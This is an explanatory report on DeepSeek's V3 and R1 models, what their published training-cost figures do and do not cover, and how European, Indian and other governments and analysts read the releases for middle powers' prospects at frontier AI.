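# How DeepSeek's 2025 releases changed the debate over middle powers' chances at frontier AI

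## What DeepSeek released and what its cost figures cover

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It released DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, on 26 December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which adds a further round of training to V3, on 20 January 2025. Both came close to the best American models of the time on standard tests. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, and that figure started a long argument about who can afford to build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time. The argument matters most to middle powers such as France, Japan, Canada and the European Union as a bloc, which have substantial economies and scientific capacity but far fewer AI resources than the United States or China.

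In 2024, the cost of frontier AI was expected to keep rising. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (compute is the computing power used to develop, train or run AI). If that trend continued, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, projected in mid-2024 that a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had said in 2023 that it was "totally hopeless" for small teams on limited budgets to compete with OpenAI in training such models. Two weeks after R1 came out,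 he told an audience in India that people may have taken the remark out of context, but he still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier, Storyboard18 reported.

Access to chips was also an obstacle. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and US export controls on advanced AI chips kept the best ones from Chinese buyers. If a frontier model required both vast sums and the newest hardware, almost no country except the United States and China could compete, and even China's chances looked doubtful.

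### V3

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it has a "mixture of experts" design. Of its 61 layers, 58 each contain 256 small networks, called "routed experts", and one shared expert that processes every token. For each token, the layer scores every routed expert, keeps the eight with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. A conventional "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation needed for training at about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token for V3, compared with 2,448 billion for the largest Llama 3.1, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion parameters.

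If the routing in such a model favours a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which eight experts the layer picks. The training software lowers the bonus of an overloaded expert and raises that of an underused one.

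*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that V3's architecture was no surprise, because Google had used a mixture of experts for machine translation in 2020 and the French company Mistral had used one in its Mixtral model by January 2024.

The second saving is in memory. When a model generates text, it uses stored "keys" and "values" for every earlier token, and with long texts these fill the chip's memory. V3 reduces this storage with multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced with its previous model, V2. The model compresses the keys and values into one short vector, stores little else, and reconstructs them when needed, which takes extra arithmetic. V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

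Third, DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. That halves the memory and in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so a single outlier can ruin the precision of every number scaled with it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek limited this problem by scaling the numbers in small groups, adding up partial results at 32 bits and keeping the most sensitive components at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

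The training ran on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for China to comply with the export controls then in force, and Washington also barred its sale there in 2023. The H800 matches the H100, the version for other markets, in computing power, but Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Slower links are a handicap for a mixture-of-experts model because the experts sit on different chips and tokens have to be sent between them. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers and scheduled the data transfers to run while the chips were calculating.

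DeepSeek published V3 with open weights, so anyone can download its learned parameters and run it. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, V3 scored 88.5, compared with 87.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 88.3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, it scored 59.1, above GPT-4o's 49.9 and below Claude's 65.0.

### R1

R1 is a reasoning model: reinforcement learning has trained it to work through a problem in writing before it answers. In reinforcement learning a model produces attempts, receives a reward for the good ones and shifts towards whatever earned the reward. DeepSeek's version is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains the settings. Each training step uses 32 questions, mostly from mathematics, programming and logic, with 16 answers from the model to each. A program checks every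 answer, by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code against tests, and adds a reward for the right format. It then grades each answer against the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, and the rest earn 0. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can change in one step. The standard alternative, PPO, uses a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO doesn't need that model because it compares each answer with the others in its group.

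DeepSeek first produced R1-Zero by applying this loop directly to the V3 base model for 10,400 steps, with no worked examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check and revise its work.

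R1-Zero was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning. It collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the resulting model and added 200,000 samples on other subjects. It then trained the V3 base model on the combined set and finished with a final round of reinforcement learning.

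DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples to teach smaller Qwen and Llama models to reason. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation, and OpenAI staff reportedly suspected DeepSeek of doing it with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, but conceded that V3's web data contained AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not rule out the charge. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, he said that other labs' attempts to replicate DeepSeek's method suggest it works well enough without OpenAI's outputs.

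### The $5.6 million and the $294,000

Most of the published V3 figure is the cost of training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Each trillion tokens took about 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on the 2,048 chips, for a total of 2.664 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.3 million. The rest of the figure covers teaching the model to handle longer texts and the post-training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The table lists these costs alongside those DeepSeek later disclosed for R1.

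| Stage | H800 chip-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making training samples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The $5.6 million is an estimate of what the chip-hours would cost to rent at an assumed price of $2 each, not a record of what DeepSeek spent. It also covers only the final training run, the computation that produces a released model. DeepSeek disclosed this at the time in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which excludes the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation is a test run that removes or changes one component to measure its effect. R&D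 compute is a broader measure that includes experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models as well as final runs. For instance, V3's post-training drew on an early model of the R1 series, and the $5.6 million excludes the cost of building that model. It also excludes salaries and chip purchases. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, believed DeepSeek had spent over $500 million on chips.

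Some people suspected that even the chip-hours were false. Epoch AI, a research group, tested them in early 2025 in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, by working out how much arithmetic the run required. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token: 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how each parameter should change. So:

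6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the per-token figure from Zhao and colleagues, the estimate is slightly higher, at 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch's total implies that the 2,048 H800s ran at about 23% of their theoretical capacity over the 55 days. That rate is unimpressive, which is evidence against the suspicion, since a run of this design on this much text should fit comfortably into the hours that DeepSeek declared. Epoch was puzzled that it took so many.

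The likely reason is the data traffic between the model's experts. Epoch calculated that if all of it had crossed the slower network between servers, the first stage of the transfer alone would have taken over 11 days, and all the stages together could have taken longer than the training run.

DeepSeek did train V3 efficiently. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and did markedly worse on benchmarks, which Epoch attributed to DeepSeek's better algorithms. Nathan Lambert pointed out in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that the largest Llama 3 took 30.8 million chip-hours, 11 times V3's total.

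DeepSeek at first gave no cost for training R1 from V3, so Epoch AI estimated one. From DeepSeek's charts, it read about 8,000 training steps and an average answer length of 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek had not given the number of answers per step, so Epoch used the figure from an earlier DeepSeek paper, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. This gave 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million, for the first round of reinforcement learning. Epoch kept $1 million as its estimate for all of the training from V3 to R1, since the later stages might raise the cost and the assumed batch might be too large, which would lower it.

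In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed the actual figure, $294,000, in the supplement to the Nature paper. The batch had indeed been far smaller. R1-Zero's training used about 5 million answers in all, compared with the more than 500 million implied by Epoch's assumptions, yet it still cost a fifth of what Epoch had estimated for that stage. The answers must have been much longer than Epoch assumed, or the chips used much less fully, so Epoch's estimate came within a factor of three or four partly by luck.

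The $294,000 covers 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1, plus the making of the training samples. It leaves out the training of V3, the model both were built on, and the preparatory experiments that, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model. Some of the press missed these exclusions, including ITPro, which compared the $294,000 with Amodei's $100 billion and declared his projection "completely shot down". The comparable cost of R1, from raw text to finished model, is about $5.9 million in chip time.

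### R1 against o1

The leading reasoning model in January 2025 was OpenAI's o1, whose full version had come out only on 5 December 2024. DeepSeek reported results for R1 and o1 on 11 measures, and o1 was ahead on 6 of them. R1 led narrowly on AIME (79.8% against 79.2%), while o1 led on GPQA Diamond (75.7% against 71.5%). The widest gap was on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where o1 scored 47.0 and R1 30.1. Two of o1's six leads are the rating and percentile from the same programming contest, so the count slightly overstates its advantage. However, DeepSeek chose the tests, and Epoch AI thought o1 was probably still slightly better overall. Epoch estimated from the V3 base model that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories.

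DeepSeek charged $2.2 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60, about 27 times as much. Epoch attributed the gap to profit margins. DeepSeek sold access at close to what it cost to run the model, while OpenAI took a large margin, although R1 may also have been somewhat more efficient. Investors reacted without waiting to learn how much of the gap came from efficiency. *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, written for The Next Platform in late January 2025, reported that Nvidia's shares were down 17.2%.

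## How Europe and other middle powers read the releases in 2025

### The hopeful reading

R1 alarmed American investors and politicians, but many European researchers and founders welcomed it. *DeepSeek shock shows Europe not out of AI race* (Barfield and Fichou, 2025), an article for the news agency AFP, collected some of their reactions. Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at the University of Cambridge, said DeepSeek was "making a mockery" of the idea that the next level of AI would take a trillion dollars. He was referring to Stargate, OpenAI's plan for $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States, made public a week earlier. Laurent Daudet, head of the French AI company LightOn, likewise said that "to innovate, you don't need $500 billion". Lawrence thought it a "tragedy" that DeepSeek had not come from Europe, which had plenty of AI talent, but he expected "more than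 one DeepSeek".

In an interview on 10 February, Arthur Mensch, head of Mistral, called DeepSeek "China's Mistral" and said it had "made extensive use of the technologies we made available in 2023". Laura Caroli reports both remarks in *DeepSeek*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Mensch had an interest in the comparison, because if DeepSeek had come close to the frontier with methods like Mistral's, investors and governments could expect as much of Mistral.

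Enthusiasts often combined three claims: that a small laboratory can train a model close to the frontier, that open weights let others build on such a model, and that cheap models help companies that only use AI. Each needs its own evidence. Doubts about what the $5.6 million covers weaken the claim about small laboratories but not the other two, because anyone could download R1 and DeepSeek published its prices.

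Most of the excitement was about training. Andreas Cleve, who runs the Danish healthcare AI company Corti, said in Semafor's *European AI firms encouraged by DeepSeek in scramble to catch up* (2025) that DeepSeek's success meant "we're not in the final inning at all". Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, concluded in an early comment that with the right talent "similar results can be obtained with much less money". Caroli made the strongest claim, writing that DeepSeek and similar "mini-models" had shown European companies that they could compete with the most advanced large models and "possibly outperform" them. R1's results don't support that, since o1 led on most of the measures DeepSeek chose. R1 also wasn't a mini-model, since it was larger than the largest Llama.

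The case for open weights was stronger. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows free commercial use. Nicolas Gaudemet, AI chief at the consultancy Onepoint, told AFP that Mistral could use DeepSeek's models to train its own and "stay in the race". Kroet and Khatsenkova report in *Is DeepSeek a wake up call for Europe's AI innovators?* that Paul De Hert, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thought the open technology was the most interesting part of the story. He argued that it reduced the advantage of countries and companies with almost unlimited resources.

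Companies that only use AI models could benefit from DeepSeek's without having to match them. Daudet described LightOn's work as building the "chassis" around the "motor" of an AI model, so cheaper models would help it. The German company Aleph Alpha, which had already given up competing to develop models, was offering DeepSeek's to its clients within days. Gaudemet predicted a price war. *DeepSeek shock shows Europe not out of AI race*, The News International's version of the AFP report, adds that he thought this could speed up the use of generative AI within companies. But a price war would hurt companies that sell their own models, such as Mistral. Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's chief executive, had long expected language models to "become a commodity" and said that European firms needed to offer something more.

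### The objections

Several EU officials took DeepSeek as a sign that Europe could finally compete, according to EU AI Policy Monitor's *DeepSeek and Trump 2.0*, an issue of a newsletter by the AI Now Institute, a research group, and Leevi Saari. The newsletter's authors disagreed, for four reasons:

- **Distribution.** If good models become cheap and plentiful, the advantage passes to companies that already have the customers. Google and Microsoft can add a model to products that millions of people use.
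- **Money.** The EU had just committed €1.5 billion to computing capacity for training models, which the authors called "a drop in the ocean" beside the investments of the large American cloud companies.
- **Cloud.** A model that is cheap to train still takes a lot of computing power to run for many users, and American companies dominate the European cloud market. Mistral trained partly on European supercomputers but needed a deal with Microsoft to serve its customers at scale.
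- **Chips.** Europe depends on American AI chips, and the outgoing Biden administration had just announced export controls that affected several EU countries, including Poland.

A companion article in IPS Journal drew on the same newsletter and concluded that the race had been "rigged from the start".

None of the four reasons rules out a European laboratory training a model like V3, which DeepSeek trained despite the export controls. The newsletter's argument is mostly about the next stage, when a laboratory has to run its model for customers and earn back the cost. DeepSeek largely avoided that problem because it had advantages that few European start-ups shared. Pajot (2025) points out in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?* that DeepSeek belonged to a hedge fund, had its own data centres and could concentrate on research without having to chase profits.

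Mahdi Yahya, founder of the British company Ori, told Semafor that the idea that capable models need less compute to train was "completely overblown", because reinforcement learning also takes a great deal of it. Ori rents out computing power, so Yahya had a financial interest in demand for it. DeepSeek's later disclosure went against his argument, as R1's additional training used only about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's training.

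The fullest economic argument came in March, in Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025). It starts with how reasoning models shift costs. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, is a huge fixed cost for the developer. Fine-tuning a finished model on worked examples costs far less. A reasoning model then uses more computing power for every answer, and the user pays for that. Competition pushes the price of an answer down towards the cost of computing it, which leaves the developer little revenue to cover training. Microsoft can recover the cost of training by bundling a model with its office software, and Meta by using one to sell advertising, but a European start-up that sells only its model has no other business to recover it from.

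Bruegel therefore considered it "highly uncertain" that the EU could successfully build its own large models. It advised policymakers to support smaller models and applications that build on existing large models. It still wanted Europe to invest in computing centres, because it expected lower prices to increase AI use so much that total demand for computation would rise, even though each answer needed less.

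Bruegel also saw a weakness in this strategy. If cheap "student" models take income away from the large "teacher" models they learn from, they may eventually have nothing better to learn from. Distillation has technical limits too, and Bruegel cited research which found that a teacher far more capable than its student produces a worse student.

DeepSeek is a poor precedent for Bruegel's advice, however. Bruegel said that Qwen, Llama and probably o1 had helped to generate R1's training samples, but DeepSeek in fact used R1's outputs to train versions of Qwen and Llama. V3 may have learned something from OpenAI's outputs, but DeepSeek had still paid to pre-train a very large model of its own, an investment that Bruegel considered too risky for Europe.

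A better precedent came in February 2025, when Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues released a model they had made by fine-tuning an existing one on just 1,000 reasoning examples. Pajot put the cost at less than $50 and noted that the model, which performed similarly to OpenAI's and DeepSeek's, attracted almost no attention. The work showed how cheaply a team can add reasoning to a model someone else has trained, but that figure excludes the cost of training the underlying model.

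Pajot, writing for the French institute IFRI, took a position between the two camps. He considered R1 a significant optimisation of existing technology rather than a revolution. He still thought efficiency gave European companies more openings, especially the many that design small, specialised models. But he called it "foolish" to stop investing in infrastructure. He wrote that distillation had made expensive models cheap to reproduce but had not yet produced any far better than those already on the market.

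### What European governments decided

European officials quickly took up the hopeful reading. "This shows that the race for AI is far from being over," Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, told reporters in Brussels in late January. The Irish Times (2025) quoted a French official helping to organise the AI Action Summit in Paris, who said that some players wanted to convey that it was "game over", but that the news from China "shows this is not the case". At the summit, held on 10 and 11 February, President Emmanuel Macron declared the EU "back in the race" and announced €109 billion for data centres and AI in France, much of it from private investors.

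Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said "the AI race is far from over" in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), using almost the same words as Regnier. She did not mention DeepSeek. She said global leadership was "still up for grabs", but that Europe should focus on adopting AI in industry and public services. She also wanted developers to compete on innovation and "not just on their access to chips". The speech thus left room for Europe both to try to reach the frontier and to make good use of what others had built.

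She then launched InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this through a group called the European AI Champions Initiative, and the EU aimed to add €50 billion. The total included a €20 billion fund for four "AI gigafactories", computing centres for training very large models. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the gigafactories would have around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as the "AI factories" already under construction. The Commission's initial contribution would come from existing EU programmes. Bruegel complained that the announcements gave few details of who had committed what.

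There is little sign that DeepSeek prompted any of this. The Commission's announcement does not mention the company and traces the AI factories to a January 2024 package. The gigafactories had already appeared in the Competitiveness Compass, an economic plan the Commission published on 29 January 2025. That was nine days after R1's release, but the EU AI Policy Monitor described the plan as essentially a translation of Mario Draghi's earlier report on European competitiveness.

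Stargate is more likely than DeepSeek to have influenced the gigafactory plan. At a working meeting during the summit, recorded in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*, von der Leyen noted that leading American companies had announced similar projects. She also said she had proposed a "CERN of AI", named after the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, some time before. The planned size of the gigafactories also suggests this, since each would have about fifty times as many chips as DeepSeek had used to train V3. DeepSeek gave European politicians a reason to say that the race was still open, but the plan they announced followed the American model of building more computing power.

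In July, Bômont and Rühlig (2025) made a related complaint in *Challenging US dominance*, written for the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). They argued that the EU's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 overlooked compute efficiency. They saw an opening for "good enough" models, which fall short of the state of the art but do a particular job well and cheaply, such as transcribing speech or monitoring machinery. They thought many companies were putting off AI because a better model was likely to come out before the companies had finished building an application on the current one. A model that is good enough for the job removes that reason to wait. The argument is convincing for a task like transcription, where extra capability soon stops mattering, but weaker where a better model lets a competitor do something that the cheaper one can't.

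Pajot likewise warned that Europe could fall into the American "bigger is better" trap, and recommended that countries pool their computing and research. He doubted that they would, because pooling them would require a common industrial plan free of national rivalries.

Regulators were warier than ministers. Data protection authorities in at least six EU countries questioned DeepSeek about its handling of personal data, which it stored in China, and Italy blocked the app within days. Officials also told Caroli they feared a race to the bottom on safety. Tests by the American firm Enkrypt AI found that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful content.

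### India and other countries outside the EU

The British government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which included a new supercomputer, earlier in January, before the DeepSeek shock. Zoi Roupakia, a researcher at Cambridge, told Semafor that Britain needed to balance such investment with innovation because it had less money than the American companies. Bômont and Rühlig saw R1 as part of a wider spread of AI development, and named India, South Korea and Japan among the countries strengthening their capabilities. They considered South Korea and Japan strong in hardware, robotics and industrial applications, but judged that neither was close to rivalling the United States or China.

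India's government openly linked its plans to DeepSeek, and it had a particular reason to welcome the releases. In Delhi in 2023, Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google India, had asked Altman whether a team of three "super-smart engineers" with $10 million rather than $100 million could build something substantial, Analytics Drift reported. Altman made his "totally hopeless" remark in reply and, in DailyAI's account, added, "You shouldn't try, and it's your job to like trying anyway." V3's published cost was little more than half of $10 million, so DeepSeek looked like a counterexample, although Pajot puts its staff at 143 rather than three.

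Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, said that DeepSeek had shown how to develop AI without massive investment, according to *India Applauds DeepSeek's Affordable AI Breakthrough* (Priyadarshini, 2025). On 30 January he promised national models. *India's foundation artificial intelligence model in 8-10 months* (Aryan, 2025) reported that at least six developers could build them within eight to ten months, or four to six months on an optimistic estimate, and that efficient algorithms would keep the cost down. Vaishnaw said the models would compete with "the best of the best in the world" (Aulakh and Das, *Govt tech support for local AI models*, 2025). He also said that India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers for Indian developers, and that AI's real impact lay in uses such as railway ticketing and cyclone prediction. His announcement thus included all three hopes that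 Europeans had conflated.

The programme behind the announcement, the IndiaAI Mission, predated R1. The government approved it in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) and began looking for suppliers of computing power that August. The new element was a call for proposals to build national models. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* notes that the ministry issued it ten days after R1's release. DeepSeek may have affected the timing, and it clearly affected how Vaishnaw presented the plan.

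In its press release, *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), the Ministry of Electronics and IT compared India's planned 18,693 chips with 2,000 for DeepSeek and 25,000 for ChatGPT. The comparison overstated India's position because only about 10,000 of its chips were available at the time, and researchers, start-ups and public agencies across the country would share them. The figure for DeepSeek also covered only the chips used for a single training run, not its whole stock. The ministry later reported in *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) that the national total had passed 34,000 by the end of May.

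ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported that by July 2026 India's government had selected 20 proposals for models, and its computing programme had allotted 9.3 million chip-hours to 237 projects of all kinds. An even split would give each project about 39,000 chip-hours, or 1.4% of what V3's final training run used, although the teams building large models presumably received much more than average.

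By late 2026 the results were modest. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, had built models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and several other teams had released smaller or more specialised ones. At least five of the selected companies were still working towards releases over the next 12 to 15 months, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). Vaishnaw's ten-month deadline had passed a year earlier. An unnamed official told the newspaper that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, but cited no test, so the percentage means little.

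On 26 November the ministry launched Chariot-1, a language model that its developer had trained from scratch in India (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). It has 11 billion parameters and uses 4 billion of them for each token (Faisal, *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*, 2026). V3, released almost two years earlier, is about 60 times as large and uses about nine times as many parameters per token. The developer designed Chariot-1 to run on anything from a data centre to a phone. A companion model produces speech in English and ten Indian languages. Chariot-1 fits the "good enough" strategy better than it fits Vaishnaw's promise to compete with the best in the world.

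Ten days before that launch, Sarvam had opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for customers on chips in India. Six of its eight models were Chinese, including one from DeepSeek, and only one was Sarvam's own. This caused an outcry because Sarvam had received public money to build an Indian alternative. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, defended the choice as a way to pay for research, but conceded that public money was in effect subsidising chips that mostly ran Chinese models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, put more of the blame on the government for backing a few chosen companies without building an industry around them. The day after Token Factory opened, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned against dependence on foreign models, in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into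 a digital colony* (2026).

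## The case that a cheap training run does not make a frontier lab

### Amodei's arithmetic

Nine days after R1's release, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* took DeepSeek's published training cost at face value but denied that it had changed the economics of AI. Amodei started from scaling laws, the finding that more training compute gives steadily better results. In his example, a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. He calls an improvement that gives the same performance for a fraction of the compute a "compute multiplier". With a multiplier of 2, a company can reach 40% for $5 million or 60% for $50 million.

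If the cost of training a given model halves, a company with $100 million still spends all of it and gets a model that would previously have cost $200 million. Amodei argued that more capable models are so valuable that companies put everything they save into training smarter ones, and usually spend more than before. He expected American laboratories to adopt any DeepSeek methods that were new to them and use them in training runs costing billions of dollars.

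He then argued that V3's cost was unremarkable. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. The American models V3 came close to were about a year old, so matching them should have cost a quarter as much. In his judgement V3 was also weaker than they were, by about a factor of 2 in compute, which halves the expected cost again:

4 (a year's progress) × 2 (a weaker model) = 8 times cheaper

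Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If it cost $45 million, V3, at $5.6 million, was 8 times cheaper, which is on trend for models a year apart. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only about 5 times cheaper and behind the trend, as Amodei suspected. But elsewhere in the essay he put the models 7 to 10 months apart. At his rate of progress, a model on trend would then be about 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper, so V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million. His conclusion still holds, but it rests on two guesses and a cost he didn't disclose exactly.

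The disclosure also supports the optimists' case. If one of the best models of 2024 cost tens of millions of dollars to train, many middle powers could have afforded its final training run before DeepSeek became widely known. The pessimistic case therefore depends on a laboratory's other costs and on how fast costs rise. Amodei expected that building AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

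He thought R1 was less impressive than V3. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new, he argued, that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and any company with a strong base model could afford that. He called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could make good reasoning models, but predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as companies raised spending on this stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. SemiAnalysis made a similar forecast two days later.

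Amodei was right that R1 was cheap to make from V3; DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000. His forecast has held up less well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) found that Chinese models had not fallen far behind on its combined index of benchmarks, although Tang Jie, head of the Chinese developer Z.ai, had said the gap might actually be widening.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend export controls, which he had called for weeks earlier. He was writing about China and mentioned American allies only when he predicted that, if China could not get millions of chips, "only the US and its allies" would have the most powerful models. He didn't say whether the allies would build any themselves. His point about spending still applies to them, because a French or Japanese laboratory with a small budget faces the same richer competitors.

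### The chips behind the training run

Amodei also cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, another version made for China. He put their cost at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many. SemiAnalysis, his source for the mix of chips, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. V3's final training run used about 2,000 chips, or 4% of the reported 50,000.

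These are outside estimates, and Amodei said he couldn't be certain of the number. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and said many H20s were still on order. Since the H20 is less efficient for training, DeepSeek may have had closer to 20,000 chips well suited to it, still ten times as many as V3 used. DeepSeek also shared its chips with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which used them for trading.

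Lambert wrote in Interconnects that pre-training experiments for V3 had probably taken two to four times the compute DeepSeek reported, or roughly $11 million to $22 million at the same $2 an hour. He put the cost of running the whole company for a year closer to $500 million. Experiments take so much compute because developers seldom know in advance which method will work. Lambert's own team at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the training recipe for its Tülu 3 release.

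This evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek misreported V3's training cost, and Epoch AI rejected that charge after checking the figures. A company can own more than $1 billion worth of servers and still train one model with $5.6 million of chip time. The mistake was to treat the $5.6 million as the cost of a laboratory that could carry out such a run.

### What followers still have to spend

Better evidence on the hidden costs came in January 2026, when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed what they spent on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared those figures with the estimated cost of the models each company released, and with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

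| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Implied cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

If the $5.9 million of chip time for V3 and R1 made up a similar share of DeepSeek's R&D compute spending, the total would be about $26 million to $61 million. That is four to ten times the published cost, but far less than SemiAnalysis's figure for DeepSeek's servers, which the company uses for years and for other purposes.

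A fast follower, a developer that reaches a capability soon after the leaders by learning from them, should be able to skip many experiments and spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Even MiniMax's result depends on a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, the share MiniMax spent on final runs falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu considered three companies too few to settle the question. They also measured spending rather than computation performed, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

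Epoch AI asked whether a laboratory can offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A new technique closes the gap only if it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one, since the gap is still tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

A laboratory can catch up by inventing better methods. Scarcity can encourage this, as with DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO. A laboratory with small training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails. But experiments take compute too, and some inventions, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute at larger scales. The richest laboratories can also outbid others for researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Google and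 OpenAI, both rich in compute, produced the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch thought being poorer was more likely to slow a laboratory's innovation than to speed it up.

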